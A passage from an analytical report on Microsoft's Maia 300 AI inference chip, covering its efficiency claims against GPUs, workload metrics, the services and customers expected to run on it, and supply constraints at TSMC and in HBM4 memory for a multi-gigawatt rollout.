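A 60-kilowatt Maia 200 rack is believable. At 750 watts each, its 48 chips would use 36 kilowatts, or 60% of the rack's power. In a Maia 300 rack, the chips use about 55%. If that share was the same in the older rack, it would draw about 66 kilowatts, and performance per watt would have improved by a factor of nearly 2.8. Both estimates of the older rack's power are consistent with Microsoft's claim of "more than 2.5".

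This makes a simple mistake in the figures unlikely, but it isn't separate evidence for them. If the forecast sevenfold gain is too high, so is the gain per watt. If decode improves only by the 5.1-fold that bandwidth explains, a Maia 300 rack would have about 1.8 times the performance per watt of a 60-kilowatt Maia 200 rack. Prefill would gain practically nothing per watt, because the rack would do 2.7 times the arithmetic with 2.8 times the power. A service that reads long files and writes short answers could therefore see much less than a 2.5-fold improvement. Using separate chips for prefill wouldn't change this, since they would also be Maia 300s.

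### Two GPU baselines, probably

The two comparisons with GPUs look alike, and it would be natural to read them as a decline, from 70% better with Maia 200 to 40% better with Maia 300. That can't be right if the new chip is 2.5 times as efficient as the old one. Take the efficiency of the GPUs in the Maia 200 comparison as 1:

- Maia 200 has an efficiency of 1.7.
- Maia 300 has 2.5 times that, or 4.25.
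- The GPU system that Maia 300 beats by 40% has 4.25 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.0.

So the GPUs in the Maia 300 comparison would have to be about three times as efficient as those in the Maia 200 comparison. This assumes that Microsoft used matching workloads and counted power the same way in both comparisons, which it may not have done. "1.7x higher" can also mean 2.7 times as high, and the newer GPUs would then have to be almost five times as efficient as the older ones.

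Microsoft probably used different GPUs in the two comparisons, since Maia 200 has to compete with the GPUs of 2026 and Maia 300 will compete with those of 2027. If the GPUs were the same, Maia 200 would produce only 56% as many tokens per watt as those GPUs on the workload behind the 40% figure (1.4 ÷ 2.5), while beating them by 70% in Teams, Copilot and Cowork. This is possible if Microsoft chose features that suit Maia 200 especially well, and the later "up to" suggests that the 1.7 was at the top of a range.

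Deutscher thinks the 40% claim probably refers to Nvidia products, but that still leaves a wide range of possible baselines. Nvidia credits its GB300 system with up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of its older Hopper platform on mixture-of-experts models (*Produce a report comparing accelerator architectures from the top chip makers*, 2026). For the newer Vera Rubin, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports a gain of 10 times over GB200, and *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports up to 30 times over GB300. A threefold difference between two GPU baselines would therefore not be unusual.

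A 40% lead would be a strong result for a company on its third chip if the baseline was Vera Rubin. It would mean much less if the baseline was GB300, which Nvidia had already replaced by the time Maia 300 was running.

### Tokens per megawatt

This measure's full name would be tokens per second per megawatt. Since a watt is one joule per second, it equals tokens per joule multiplied by a million.

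Cloud companies care about tokens per megawatt because a data centre can only draw as much power as its grid connection allows, and getting a larger connection can take years. If Maia 300 really does produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than GPUs, a 100-megawatt Maia site can do the work of a 140-megawatt GPU site, or match a 100-megawatt GPU site with 29% less power.

The saving on the electricity bill is less important. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt costs about $700,000 a year. It supplies six Maia 300 racks, which hold 576 chips in total, and even at an assumed $10,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $6 million. Tokens per megawatt leaves out that cost. If power is easy to get, a system could lead on this measure and still cost more per token. For Maia 200, Microsoft claimed 1.7 times the tokens per watt but only 30% more performance per dollar, though the two figures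 may have different baselines.

Practitioners have questioned the tokens-per-watt claim, which InfoQ says led the announcement. The claim is open to question because tokens per megawatt can vary widely on the same machine, depending on the situation. The table applies the same calculation to Maia 300 in several situations. The calculation covers only decode, assumes peak memory speed and uses the rack's maximum power, which is about 1.74 kilowatts per chip.

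| Model | Conversation length | Time per token | Users per chip | Tokens per second per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion weights | 1,000 tokens | 16 ms | 2,044 | 73 million |
| 40 billion weights | 20,000 tokens | 16 ms | 102 | 3.7 million |
| 40 billion weights | 20,000 tokens | 2 ms | 6 | 1.7 million |
| 40 billion weights | 100,000 tokens | 16 ms | 20 | 0.7 million |
| 400 billion weights, same cache per token | 20,000 tokens | 16 ms | 33 | 1.2 million |

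Conversation length has by far the largest effect on output. Lengthening a conversation from 1,000 tokens to 100,000 cuts output to a hundredth, because the chip has to read a hundred times as much cache for each new token. Using a model ten times the size cuts output by about two thirds. Making replies eight times as fast halves it, because the chip serves fewer users each time it reads the model's weights.

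All of this affects comparisons between chips because they don't all react in the same way. Maia 300 has a lot of bandwidth relative to its arithmetic capacity, so it does comparatively well on long conversations, while a GPU with more arithmetic capacity does comparatively well on prompts and on large batches of short requests. Microsoft can get a bigger or smaller lead over the same GPU by changing the workload.

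Token totals also depend on which tokens a company counts. The user with the contract sends 20,000 tokens and gets 200 back, so a company that counts both can report 101 times as many tokens for this request as one that counts only the reply. If the system still has the contract cached from an earlier question, it reprocesses hardly any of the 20,000 tokens, but the total may still include them. Agents make this problem worse because they repeatedly send much the same text to the model.

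Performance per megawatt also depends on which power is counted. With 20,000-token conversations, one Maia 300 in the table produces about 6,400 tokens per second. That works out to 6.7 million tokens per second per megawatt counting only the chip's own 950 watts, or 3.7 million counting its share of the rack's power. Assuming cooling and other losses in the building add 20%, the figure falls to 3.1 million. A company that counted only its own chips' power but its competitor's whole racks could erase the competitor's 40% lead, or show a 40% lead of its own that didn't exist. Microsoft writes of "GPU-based systems", which suggests that it compared complete systems, at least for Maia 300.

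The results also depend on whether maximum or average power is used. Much of the arithmetic hardware is idle during decode, so the rack probably draws less than 167 kilowatts. Average power is better for estimating an energy bill. Maximum power matters more for deciding how many racks a grid connection can support, unless the operator has software that keeps the racks from peaking together.

### What would a fair test look like?

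A test that settled the 40% claim would have to fix or report at least these things:

- the model, its number formats, and a check that rounding has not made its answers worse
- the lengths of the prompts and replies, and how much of each prompt the system can reuse
- the longest acceptable wait for the first token and between later ones
- the number of output tokens, separately from input tokens
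- the average and peak power at the rack's input over a long run, including switches and host processors, with cooling listed separately
- the exact GPU system and software version

A fair comparison should also give results at several response speeds, since a single speed can hide the range where the other system is better. Nvidia or AMD should get the chance to tune the GPU software, because Microsoft's engineers can spend months tuning Maia kernels for one model, and a GPU running standard software would look worse than it has to.

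MLPerf Inference, the best-known public benchmark for this kind of work, has many of these rules. MLCommons, an industry consortium, sets the models, the required accuracy and, for tests that imitate live services, the response times. In its interactive test with the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, for instance, a system must produce the first token within 450 milliseconds and later ones at an average of no more than 40 milliseconds each. Other companies review the results before publication, but measuring power is optional and many entrants leave it out.

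No Maia chip appears to have an MLPerf result. Microsoft could enter one without selling it, because the benchmark has a category for research and internal systems. But entering takes engineering time, and a company that doesn't sell chips has less to gain from a good score.

InferenceMAX, which SemiAnalysis launched in October 2025, is closer to the kind of benchmark needed to test the 40% claim. It runs open models repeatedly as their software changes and plots output against response speed, along with estimates of throughput per megawatt. It began with Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and the planned additions included Google's and Amazon's chips but not Maia.

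Published material on Maia 200 doesn't fill the gap. Microsoft's measurements from Hot Chips, as ServeTheHome reported them, include no figure for tokens per watt. *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (Shrout, 2026), an editorial labelled as sponsored, treats leadership in performance per watt as a design target. Microsoft had already promised "industry leading tokens per dollar and per watt" at the chip's launch, so the 1.7 figure at least gives outsiders a number to test.

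Customers can test only part of what Microsoft claims. A customer who knew that a cloud service ran on Maia could time its responses and compare its price with that of a GPU service. But customers can't measure tokens per megawatt themselves, because that requires a power meter on the rack, and the racks are in Microsoft's buildings.

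## Which services and customers will run on Maia?

Maia 300 will not handle customers' requests until 2027, so anyone using a Maia chip today is using Maia 200. McCallion reports that Maia 200 already runs production work for Copilot, as well as models from OpenAI and Microsoft's MAI team. Microsoft planned to add GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, and Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models, by the end of 2026.

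### What runs on Maia now

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. The Straits Times specifies Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant in programs such as Word and Outlook, while McCallion refers to "Microsoft Copilot", which is also the name of a free chatbot. Neither says what share of requests Maia 200 handles. Chiappetta called the chip's Copilot work "limited", so GPUs probably still produce many Copilot answers.

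Maia 200 also runs open-source models. Microsoft has installed it in the United States, Europe and Australia. Microsoft's teams use it for generating synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, according to IT Brief UK. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, software scores them, and a training system adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so a chip designed only for inference can do that part.

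Sources conflict on when Foundry started running on Maia. IT Brief UK's account of the January launch lists Foundry, Microsoft 365 Copilot and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 among the services Maia 200 was already accelerating. In October, Microsoft described Foundry's use of Maia as still to come. The January list may have included planned uses, or Maia 200 may have served a few Foundry models from the start, with the larger move to follow.

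*MS, 엔비디아 의존 줄인다⋯자체 AI 칩 '마이아 300' 공개* (정, 2026) reported that Microsoft was expected to say more about its chip strategy in November at Ignite, its annual conference in San Francisco. But Maia is not among the highlights listed in the summary of InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026). *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, a post by Microsoft product manager Brady (2026), opens with an overview of new features that doesn't mention Maia either. The only hardware it mentions is GPUs, for a service that trains customers' models.

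Microsoft announced volume production of Maia 200 in November, but that doesn't mean it has moved a service to the chips. As of early December, it appeared not to have confirmed either move. It still had a few weeks left, and it could also move some Foundry models without announcing it.

### What each service needs from the hardware

| Service | Typical job | Main demand on the hardware | Maia status in early December 2026 |
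|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | answering questions about a user's files and email | long prompts, quick replies | partly on Maia 200 |
| Teams | summarising meetings | long prompts, low cost | some features on Maia 200 |
| Cowork | carrying out office tasks in many steps | many model calls, growing context | some features on Maia 200 |
| GitHub Copilot | suggesting code, running coding agents | very quick replies or very long contexts | due by the end of 2026 |
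| Foundry | whatever customers build | varies | due by the end of 2026 |

The status of Teams and Cowork is an inference from Microsoft's claim of up to 1.7 times the tokens per watt in those products.

When someone asks Copilot what a client said about the budget, software first searches their email and files and adds relevant passages to the prompt. A ten-word question can become a prompt of several thousand tokens. The user is waiting, so both prefill and decode have to be quick.

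Teams meeting summaries are less urgent. Few people mind waiting an extra minute for one, so Microsoft can use large batches or run the work when the chips are less busy. At 150 words a minute, an hour-long meeting produces a transcript of about 12,000 tokens, and a summary may take 400. On the example model with 40 billion weights, a Maia 300 serving 100 such requests together would need 70 milliseconds of prefill and 39 milliseconds of decode per summary. A Maia 200 would need 95 milliseconds of prefill and 101 of decode. The new chip is only about 1.8 times as fast at this job because much of the work is prefill, which speeds up less than decode.

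Cowork, which carries out tasks for users, fits Maia 300 better. Suppose a task takes 40 model calls, each writing 200 tokens with 20,000 tokens of context. With 50 users on a chip, writing those 8,000 tokens takes 173 seconds on Maia 200 and 67 on Maia 300. A faster chip doesn't shorten the time the agent spends opening files, searching and waiting for other programs.

One of GitHub Copilot's jobs is to suggest code while a programmer is typing, which is useful only if the suggestion arrives almost at once. Microsoft built a small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, and tuned it for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and for VS Code, its code editor. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) gives the model's size as 5 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 2.5 gigabytes, which Maia 300 could read in 0.14 milliseconds. A 30-token suggestion would need 30 such reads, or about 4 milliseconds,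 which is less than the request usually spends travelling to the data centre and back. For a model this small, Maia 300 would help Microsoft serve more programmers per chip but would hardly make the suggestions feel faster.

Coding agents need far more memory, because they read whole files and run tests between model calls. With a context of 100,000 tokens, the example model's KV cache takes up 13 gigabytes, so one Maia 300 has room for about 20 agents. While an agent waits for its tests, the system can keep the cache in place, move it or delete it. Fetching the cache from another chip at 375 GB/s takes 35 milliseconds, while rebuilding it takes at least 580 milliseconds of prefill. Keeping a copy is therefore usually worthwhile if there is memory for it.

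The day before Microsoft's Build conference in June, GitHub replaced flat-rate Copilot subscriptions with credits that users spend based on the tokens they use. Some users projected that agent work would cost them 10 to 50 times as much, according to The AI Economy's *Microsoft's MAI Slate Just Became a Real Portfolio*. Cheaper inference on Maia could lower those bills, but only if Microsoft passes on the savings.

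Foundry is the hardest service to plan for because its customers choose the model, prompt length and speed they need, so Microsoft knows less about the workload in advance. Popular models with steady traffic are the most likely to move to Maia first, because their use justifies the work of tuning them for the chip. Other models may stay on GPUs indefinitely, so "Foundry on Maia" could mean anything from a few models to most of them.

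### What would make Maia "primary"?

Most of Microsoft's inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs when it announced Maia 300, according to 新浪财经's *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (2026). Microsoft wants its own hardware to do most of the work for its AI software, but has set no date for that. It also hasn't explained how it would measure "most", and whether it meets the goal can depend on the measure it chooses.

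Suppose Microsoft's customers make 1,000 requests. Of these, 900 are short chats with 500 tokens in and 500 out, and 100 are agent tasks with 40 model calls each. If Maia handles all the chats and GPUs handle all the agents, Maia has:

- 90% of the users' requests
- 18% of the calls to a model
- about 5% of the computing work, if each agent call adds 1,000 tokens to a 20,000-token context already in the cache
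- about 1% of the computing work, if the system has to process all 20,000 tokens again on every call

The last two figures measure work by the example model's processing times on Maia 300, whichever chip does it. In this case, Microsoft could truthfully call Maia its primary system for requests even though GPUs did nearly all the work and accounted for most of the cost.

A more demanding definition would require Maia to produce more than half the tokens for Microsoft's products, while handling a similar mix of models and prompt lengths to the GPUs. If Maia 300 produces 40% more tokens per megawatt than the GPUs, it would need about 42% of the total power used for this work to produce half the tokens (1 ÷ 2.4), compared with 50% if the two systems were equally efficient.

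Maia's share of the work could reach half without Microsoft removing any GPUs. If demand doubled and all the additional work went to Maia, its share would reach half even if it started at zero. Demand for AI services has been growing quickly, so this is more plausible than Microsoft replacing GPUs it has already paid for.

InfoQ describes the commitment as applying to Microsoft's own products, and The Express Tribune refers to "internal AI services". It therefore doesn't appear to cover the GPUs that Azure rents to other companies to train and run their own models. If Azure had 10 gigawatts of AI hardware and used 3 gigawatts for Microsoft's products, Maia could produce half the tokens for those products with 1.25 gigawatts, and GPUs could still account for almost 90% of Azure's AI power.

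It is also unclear whether Microsoft counts the OpenAI models it sells through Foundry as one of its own services. If it does, Maia has to handle much more work to become the primary chip, and Microsoft has less control over what that work involves.

### Moving a model to a new chip

A model is a set of weights and a description of the calculations to perform on them. Neither is specific to one chip, so engineers can move a model from a GPU to Maia without retraining it, but they have to replace much of the software that runs it.

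Developers usually start with a model written in PyTorch and let a compiler translate its operations. Standard matrix multiplications should work with ready-made kernels, but an unusual form of attention or a new way of choosing experts may need a new kernel. Microsoft's development kit for Maia 200 includes a simulator and a cost calculator, so developers can look for problems before they have access to a chip.

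Next, engineers decide how to divide the weights and KV cache between chips, and on Maia 300 between chiplets too. They also choose a number format for each part of the model. Maia 200 is much slower with 16-bit numbers, so engineers have a strong reason to convert a model that uses them on a GPU.

Engineers can then check accuracy by giving the original and converted models the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to the next token. Small differences are normal even in the same number format, because chips may add long lists of numbers in a different order and round at different points. Suppose the converted model picks a different token once in every thousand. About 39% of 500-token replies would then differ somewhere (1 − 0.999^500). Most differences might be harmless changes of wording, but even one can make a program or calculation wrong.

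Engineers therefore also need large tests of complete tasks. If a model gets 80% of 1,000 questions right, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so a single score can't reliably reveal a one-point loss of accuracy. Giving both versions of the model the same questions and comparing their answers one by one makes small losses easier to find. The tests should also include long prompts, other languages and agent tasks, where rounding may cause errors that don't show up on short English questions.

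MAI models should be the easiest to move to Maia, because Microsoft can design them for the chip from the start, for example by training them with 4-bit rounding or choosing layer sizes that divide evenly between chiplets. One candidate is MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model that Microsoft (2026) announced at Build in June. It uses 35 billion parameters for each token, so it would need slightly less arithmetic per token than the 40-billion-weight example. Its context of up to 256,000 tokens also suits a chip with a lot of memory bandwidth. Microsoft hasn't said which MAI models run on Maia 200.

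Price is a large part of Microsoft's case for these models. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), published during Ignite, reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price. Running such a model on its own chip could let Microsoft keep more of that lower price as profit. A low price alone doesn't show that a model runs on Maia, since a smaller model is cheaper to run on any hardware.

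OpenAI's models require more coordination because Microsoft doesn't decide how they work or when they change. Maia 200 was running GPT-5.2 at its launch in January, and by November Microsoft AI was comparing its models with GPT-6.1 Sol. A kernel tuned for one version may work well for the next if the design is similar. If it isn't, the new model probably has to start on GPUs while engineers adapt it for Maia. Maia's share of the work falls each time users switch to a model it can't yet run.

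Anyone can download open-weight models, so Microsoft can tune them for Maia without permission or private design documents. Many share a basic structure, so one set of kernels can serve several families. But developers publish new models constantly, and Microsoft has to decide which will attract enough customers to justify the tuning.

### Sending requests to two kinds of chip

Once a model works on both Maia and GPUs, Microsoft needs software to route each request. A cautious operator would start by copying some live requests to Maia without showing users its responses. If speed and accuracy were good enough, it could send 1% of real traffic there, then gradually more, and move traffic back to GPUs if errors increased.

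After that, a router can choose a chip based on the prompt's length, the required speed and each system's spare capacity. When a customer requires its data to stay in a particular country, the router can use Maia only if Microsoft has installed it there.

A conversation can move to a different type of chip partway through, but the KV cache may use a different number format or layout on each system. The new chip would then have to convert the cache or process the conversation again. A router would normally keep a conversation on one type of chip and move it only if something failed or became overloaded.

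Foundry also offers a model router, which chooses between models. That choice affects users much more than the choice of chip, because two models can answer the same question quite differently.

Most users would not notice a move to Maia. The product would look the same, and as Peddie points out, changing the hardware does not have to change the model. Replies might start sooner or appear faster, particularly in long conversations, but Microsoft could instead keep the speed the same and serve more people per chip. Developers who run the same prompt repeatedly might see slightly different wording. They would have more reason to care if the model made more mistakes after being converted to run on Maia, or if Microsoft changed its prices or usage limits.

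### Will outside customers use it?

A business that calls a model through Foundry could use Maia without knowing it. Microsoft would choose the chip, tune the software and charge for the tokens. This is the easiest way for Microsoft to sell Maia's computing power, because customers don't have to learn about the hardware.

Renting Maia servers directly would be a bigger step, since customers would run their own models and handle kernels and memory placement themselves. Microsoft appears not to have published a date or price for renting the chip. It does rent out other processors of its own design. InfoQ's summary of Ignite lists virtual machines based on Cobalt 200, Microsoft's general-purpose processor, which can run much existing software with little change. Maia requires much more adaptation, and any Maia chip Microsoft rents out is unavailable for Copilot.

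Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would be an especially valuable customer. Before the launch, the French site Developpez.com reported in *Microsoft s'apprête à intensifier ses efforts dans les puces d'IA Maia* that Microsoft was trying to persuade large cloud customers, including Anthropic, to adopt Maia 300. Neither company appears to have announced an agreement by early December.

When Anthropic made its Claude models generally available on Azure in June, they ran on Nvidia GB300 GPUs, according to *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure* (Mujtaba, 2026). Programmers can also choose Claude in Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, so without an agreement covering Maia, Microsoft would have to run some of Copilot's work on other chips.

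Anthropic has reasons to consider Maia. It needs a lot of inference capacity and already has experience with chips from several companies. If Microsoft offered a low enough price per token, the savings could pay for the engineering work. Microsoft would be able to spread its design costs over more chips, and would gain a customer able to compare Maia with the alternatives on a real workload.

But Anthropic would have to adapt each new Claude model to another chip, and it couldn't easily switch that chip to training when demand for inference fell. It might also have to give Microsoft's engineers details of how Claude works so they could tune the kernels. That could be uncomfortable because Microsoft is developing MAI models that compete with Claude. Microsoft AI advertises MAI Code 2 as having 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price.

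## Can Microsoft get enough chips for a multi-gigawatt rollout?

Microsoft must get enough Maia 300 chips made before it can offer them to a customer as large as Anthropic. In August 2026, two months before the launch, The Information reported that Microsoft was in talks with TSMC for capacity to make more than 300,000 of them for delivery in 2027. *Microsoft plans to ramp up AI chip output* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Business Standard, relays the report, which cites unnamed people.

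Microsoft eventually wants more than a million chips, but component supply and talks with TSMC could limit that number, according to the same report, as described in Milwaukee Sun's *Microsoft eyes September launch for Maia 300 AI chip*. Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of Maia 200 chips by then, according to 蕃新聞's *微軟自研AI晶片Maia 300擴產 傳台積電奪逾30萬顆大單* (2026), so even 300,000 Maia 300 chips would be at least three times as many.

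Andrew Wall, the general manager of Azure Maia, told Barron's that the reported figures did not reflect the full scale of the plan, but he wouldn't give a production number. In October, Microsoft said it could deploy more than a million chips in 2027. Neither Microsoft nor TSMC appears to have confirmed an order by early December, though TSMC rarely discusses individual customers' orders.

### How many chips make a gigawatt?

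A Maia 300 rack holds 96 accelerators and draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.74 kilowatts per accelerator. At that rate, 300,000 chips need about 520 megawatts, and one gigawatt can power about 575,000.

| Maia 300 chips | Racks | Power of the racks | With 20% added for the building |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3,125 | 0.52 GW | 0.63 GW |
| 575,000 | 5,990 | 1.0 GW | 1.2 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 10,417 | 1.74 GW | 2.1 GW |
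| 1,150,000 | 11,979 | 2.0 GW | 2.4 GW |

The rack figure excludes the building's cooling, the power lost on the way to the racks, and the ordinary servers and storage that an AI service needs. It also excludes the switches that connect racks to each other, if those sit elsewhere. However, racks rarely all draw their maximum power at once. The 20% in the last column is an assumption.

"Multi-gigawatt" means at least two gigawatts. The 300,000 chips in The Information's report would account for about a quarter of that. A million chips would fall slightly short of two gigawatts if Microsoft counts only the power used by the racks, and slightly exceed it if Microsoft counts the whole building. Microsoft does not appear to have said which it counts.

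Counting Maia 200 chips as well makes little difference. If a Maia 200 rack draws about 60 kilowatts, as Microsoft's efficiency claims imply, each of its 48 chips accounts for 1.25 kilowatts, and 100,000 of them would add only 125 megawatts. Microsoft would need nearly 1.2 million Maia 200 chips to get from 520 megawatts to two gigawatts.

### When could Microsoft reach two gigawatts?

Microsoft has promised only that the multi-gigawatt deployments will start in 2027. How soon it reaches two gigawatts depends on how many chips it gets in the first year and how quickly deliveries grow after that.

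| Chips delivered in 2027 | Deliveries in later years | Rack power at the end of 2027 | Two gigawatts of racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | the same each year | 0.52 GW | late 2030 |
| 300,000 | double each year | 0.52 GW | early 2029 |
| 600,000 | the same each year | 1.04 GW | late 2028 |
| 1,000,000 | the same each year | 1.74 GW | early 2028 |

These dates are optimistic because they leave no time after delivery to build the chips into trays, test the racks and connect them to power, cooling and the network. Mass production of Maia 200 slipped by at least six months, and a similar delay would push much of Maia 300's 2027 supply into 2028.

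Microsoft therefore looks unlikely to reach two gigawatts during 2027, even if it gets a million chips. Late 2028 or 2029 is more plausible and would still fit what Microsoft announced.

### TSMC's factories

The computing chiplets use N2P, part of TSMC's N2 family of 2-nanometre processes, the first of which entered volume production in late 2025. TSMC said on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call that it expected the family's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. Production is still early and expensive, and rising 2-nanometre shipments reduced the company's gross margin that quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

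A rough estimate suggests that Microsoft needs only a small part of this capacity. Suppose Maia 300's four computing chiplets have the same total area as Maia 200's single die, so that each is about 205 square millimetres. A wafer holds about 300 chiplets of that size. With the flaw rate from the earlier example, about 245 would work, enough for about 60 processors. A million Maia 300s would then take about 17,000 wafers, and 300,000 would take about 5,000.

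TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter. Its 2-nanometre chips brought in 8% of wafer revenue, or at most $3.7 billion. At an assumed $30,000 per wafer, that is around 125,000 wafers in three months, or 500,000 a year. A million Maia 300s would use 3 or 4% of those wafers, and a smaller share once capacity doubles. If the chiplets were twice as large, the share would still be below 10%.

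Other companies want the same wafers. TSMC attributes the demand for N2 to smartphones as well as AI and other high-performance computing, and it plans capacity with its customers years ahead. It can't quickly add more, since manufacturing equipment is also in short supply. A customer that triples its request a year before delivery therefore depends on TSMC having spare capacity or another customer needing less. Higher component prices have weakened demand for cheaper consumer devices, which might help Microsoft a little.

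Microsoft is also in a poor position to bargain. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said TSMC was becoming more open about the power its technology and scale give it over customers. Microsoft would have to redo much of the chip's design to move it to another manufacturer, because its engineers designed the circuits for TSMC's process.

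The 3-nanometre chiplets could also be a problem. They are the cheaper part of the processor, but a package can't work without them, and TSMC's 3-nanometre factories are in heavy demand. TSMC normally stops expanding a process once it reaches its planned capacity, but it is making an exception for 3 nanometres by building new factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan and converting 5-nanometre equipment. Only two of the new factories are due to start production in 2027, one in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half and the second Arizona factory in the third quarter. New factories produce little at first, so neither is likely to help Microsoft much that year.

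### Putting the package together

A factory must join the chiplets and memory stacks before they can be used. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) process, the parts sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with much finer wiring than an ordinary circuit board. Microsoft could use CoWoS or a similar method for Maia 300. 蕃新聞 predicts that the chip will add to demand for CoWoS, but the article also assigns the order to TSMC's 3-nanometre process and doesn't mention the 2-nanometre one, so its manufacturing details are not very reliable.

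Package size shouldn't be an obstacle. TSMC already mass-produces packages of about 4,300 square millimetres, five times the largest area a lithography machine can print at once. Maia 300's computing chiplets and memory probably need around 2,000 square millimetres, plus space for the other chiplets and the gaps between parts.

Packaging capacity is a bigger concern, because an interposer is much larger than a chiplet. If each interposer measures 55 millimetres on a side, about 16 fit on a wafer. A million processors would then need more than 60,000 interposer wafers, nearly four times the number of N2P wafers. Some packages will also fail during assembly. TSMC plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, but it has not said how much packaging capacity Microsoft will get.

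蕃新聞 names the American company Marvell as Microsoft's partner in custom chip design. Microsoft appears not to have confirmed that Marvell worked on Maia 300, and the article gets the manufacturing process wrong, so it may also be wrong about Marvell.

### Eight million stacks of memory

Each Maia 300 needs eight stacks of HBM4, so 300,000 chips need 2.4 million stacks and a million need 8 million. If 14% of packages failed, as in the earlier assembly example, making a million working Maia 300s would take about 9.3 million stacks. With 12 layers in each stack, that is more than 110 million memory chips.

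Three companies can supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race* that the market would switch from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of 2026. Microsoft therefore has to increase its orders just as its competitors move to HBM4.

Nvidia got HBM4 first, with SK Hynix reportedly starting to ship it mass-produced chips in late June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). In July, Nvidia and SK Hynix's parent, SK Group, announced a long-term HBM4 supply deal for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems as part of a $500 billion partnership (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Secures SK Hynix HBM Memory In $500B AI Infrastructure Deal*).

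SK Hynix took 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANI's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026). That figure predates the switch to HBM4, so the company's HBM4 share could be different. Its deal with Nvidia may not take all of its output, but a smaller buyer can expect to wait longer or pay more when memory is short.

Microsoft has one advantage in securing memory because Maia 300 needs only about 8.8 gigabits per second from each data pin, 10% more than the 8 gigabits in the HBM4 standard. Microsoft may be able to use memory stacks that are too slow for customers with stricter requirements, and it could buy from more than one maker. Neither Microsoft nor any memory company appears to have said who will supply the chip's memory.

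Memory looks like the tightest manufacturing limit. Microsoft's estimated share of 2-nanometre output is small, but each Maia 300 needs as many HBM4 stacks as an Nvidia Rubin GPU. Using fewer stacks would reduce the chip's bandwidth, which is the main reason for the design.

### Sites, power and optical links

Microsoft may not need new sites for Maia, because it can put the racks in buildings it had planned to fill with GPUs, including older air-cooled ones if it adds heat exchangers. The power Maia uses there would then be unavailable for GPUs. If Maia really produces 40% more tokens per megawatt, Microsoft has a good reason to make that trade, but only for models that already run well on Maia.

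TSMC has looked into the power problem because it doesn't want to build factories for chips that customers can't power. On the October call, it said its own teams had checked construction and electricity supply at American data centres, and that cloud providers were well prepared. This is encouraging because TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and would suffer if it were wrong. But it was also defending that spending to investors, and it gave no details about Microsoft.

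Even with the power in place, installing the chips would be a large job. To install a million chips at an even pace over 2027, Microsoft would have to set up about 29 racks a day, or 57 a day if deliveries began in July.

The network between racks needs parts that may also be scarce. Optical links use lasers to send data, and an analyst on TSMC's call described the supply of networking lasers as tight. If Maia 300's 750 GB/s between racks counts both directions together, each chip needs the equivalent of nearly four 800-gigabit optical modules, and the switches at the other end need as many again. At that rate, 300,000 chips would need more than 2 million modules. Microsoft could start with smaller clusters and fewer links between racks, which would be enough for many models.

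Money is less likely to limit the project. The Express Tribune reports that Microsoft expects capital spending of more than $175 billion for 2026. A million chips at an assumed $10,000 each would cost $10 billion, less than 6% of that. Buildings, racks and power connections would add a lot to the cost, but Microsoft would need most of them for GPUs too.

### How to tell whether the rollout is on time

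Microsoft has not published a schedule for 2027. The dates below combine promises from Microsoft and TSMC with estimates of when each step has to happen.

- **End of 2026:** GitHub Copilot and Foundry are due to be running on Maia 200. A delay would suggest that software, and not only chip supply, could slow down Maia 300.
- **Late 2026 to early 2027:** 蕃新聞 expects new orders connected with Microsoft to show up at ASE and KYEC, two Taiwanese companies that package and test chips.
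- **Late January 2027:** Microsoft normally reports its results around this time. A statement that Maia 300 had entered volume production would be a good sign, while another mention of "2027" would add nothing.
- **First half of 2027:** TSMC's new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan is due to start production.
- **Around the middle of 2027:** Maia 300 should be answering real requests. A first rack in December would technically meet Microsoft's promise, but would leave no time to install hundreds of thousands of chips that year. This is also about the last moment to start wafers for delivery in 2027, because an advanced wafer typically takes three to five months to make, before packaging and testing.
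- **Third quarter of 2027:** TSMC's second Arizona factory is due to begin 3-nanometre production.
- **End of 2027:** Microsoft should have received about 3,100 racks' worth of chips if it got the 300,000 in The Information's report, or 10,400 if it got a million. If it gives only a power figure, the equivalents are 0.52 and 1.74 gigawatts, not counting the buildings.

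## How does Maia 300 compare with the chips of Google, Amazon and OpenAI?

Maia 300 will compete with several new chips when it arrives in 2027. Google and OpenAI both planned to start supplying their newest chips by the end of 2026, and Amazon expects to deploy its next one in the second half of 2027.

### The newest chips

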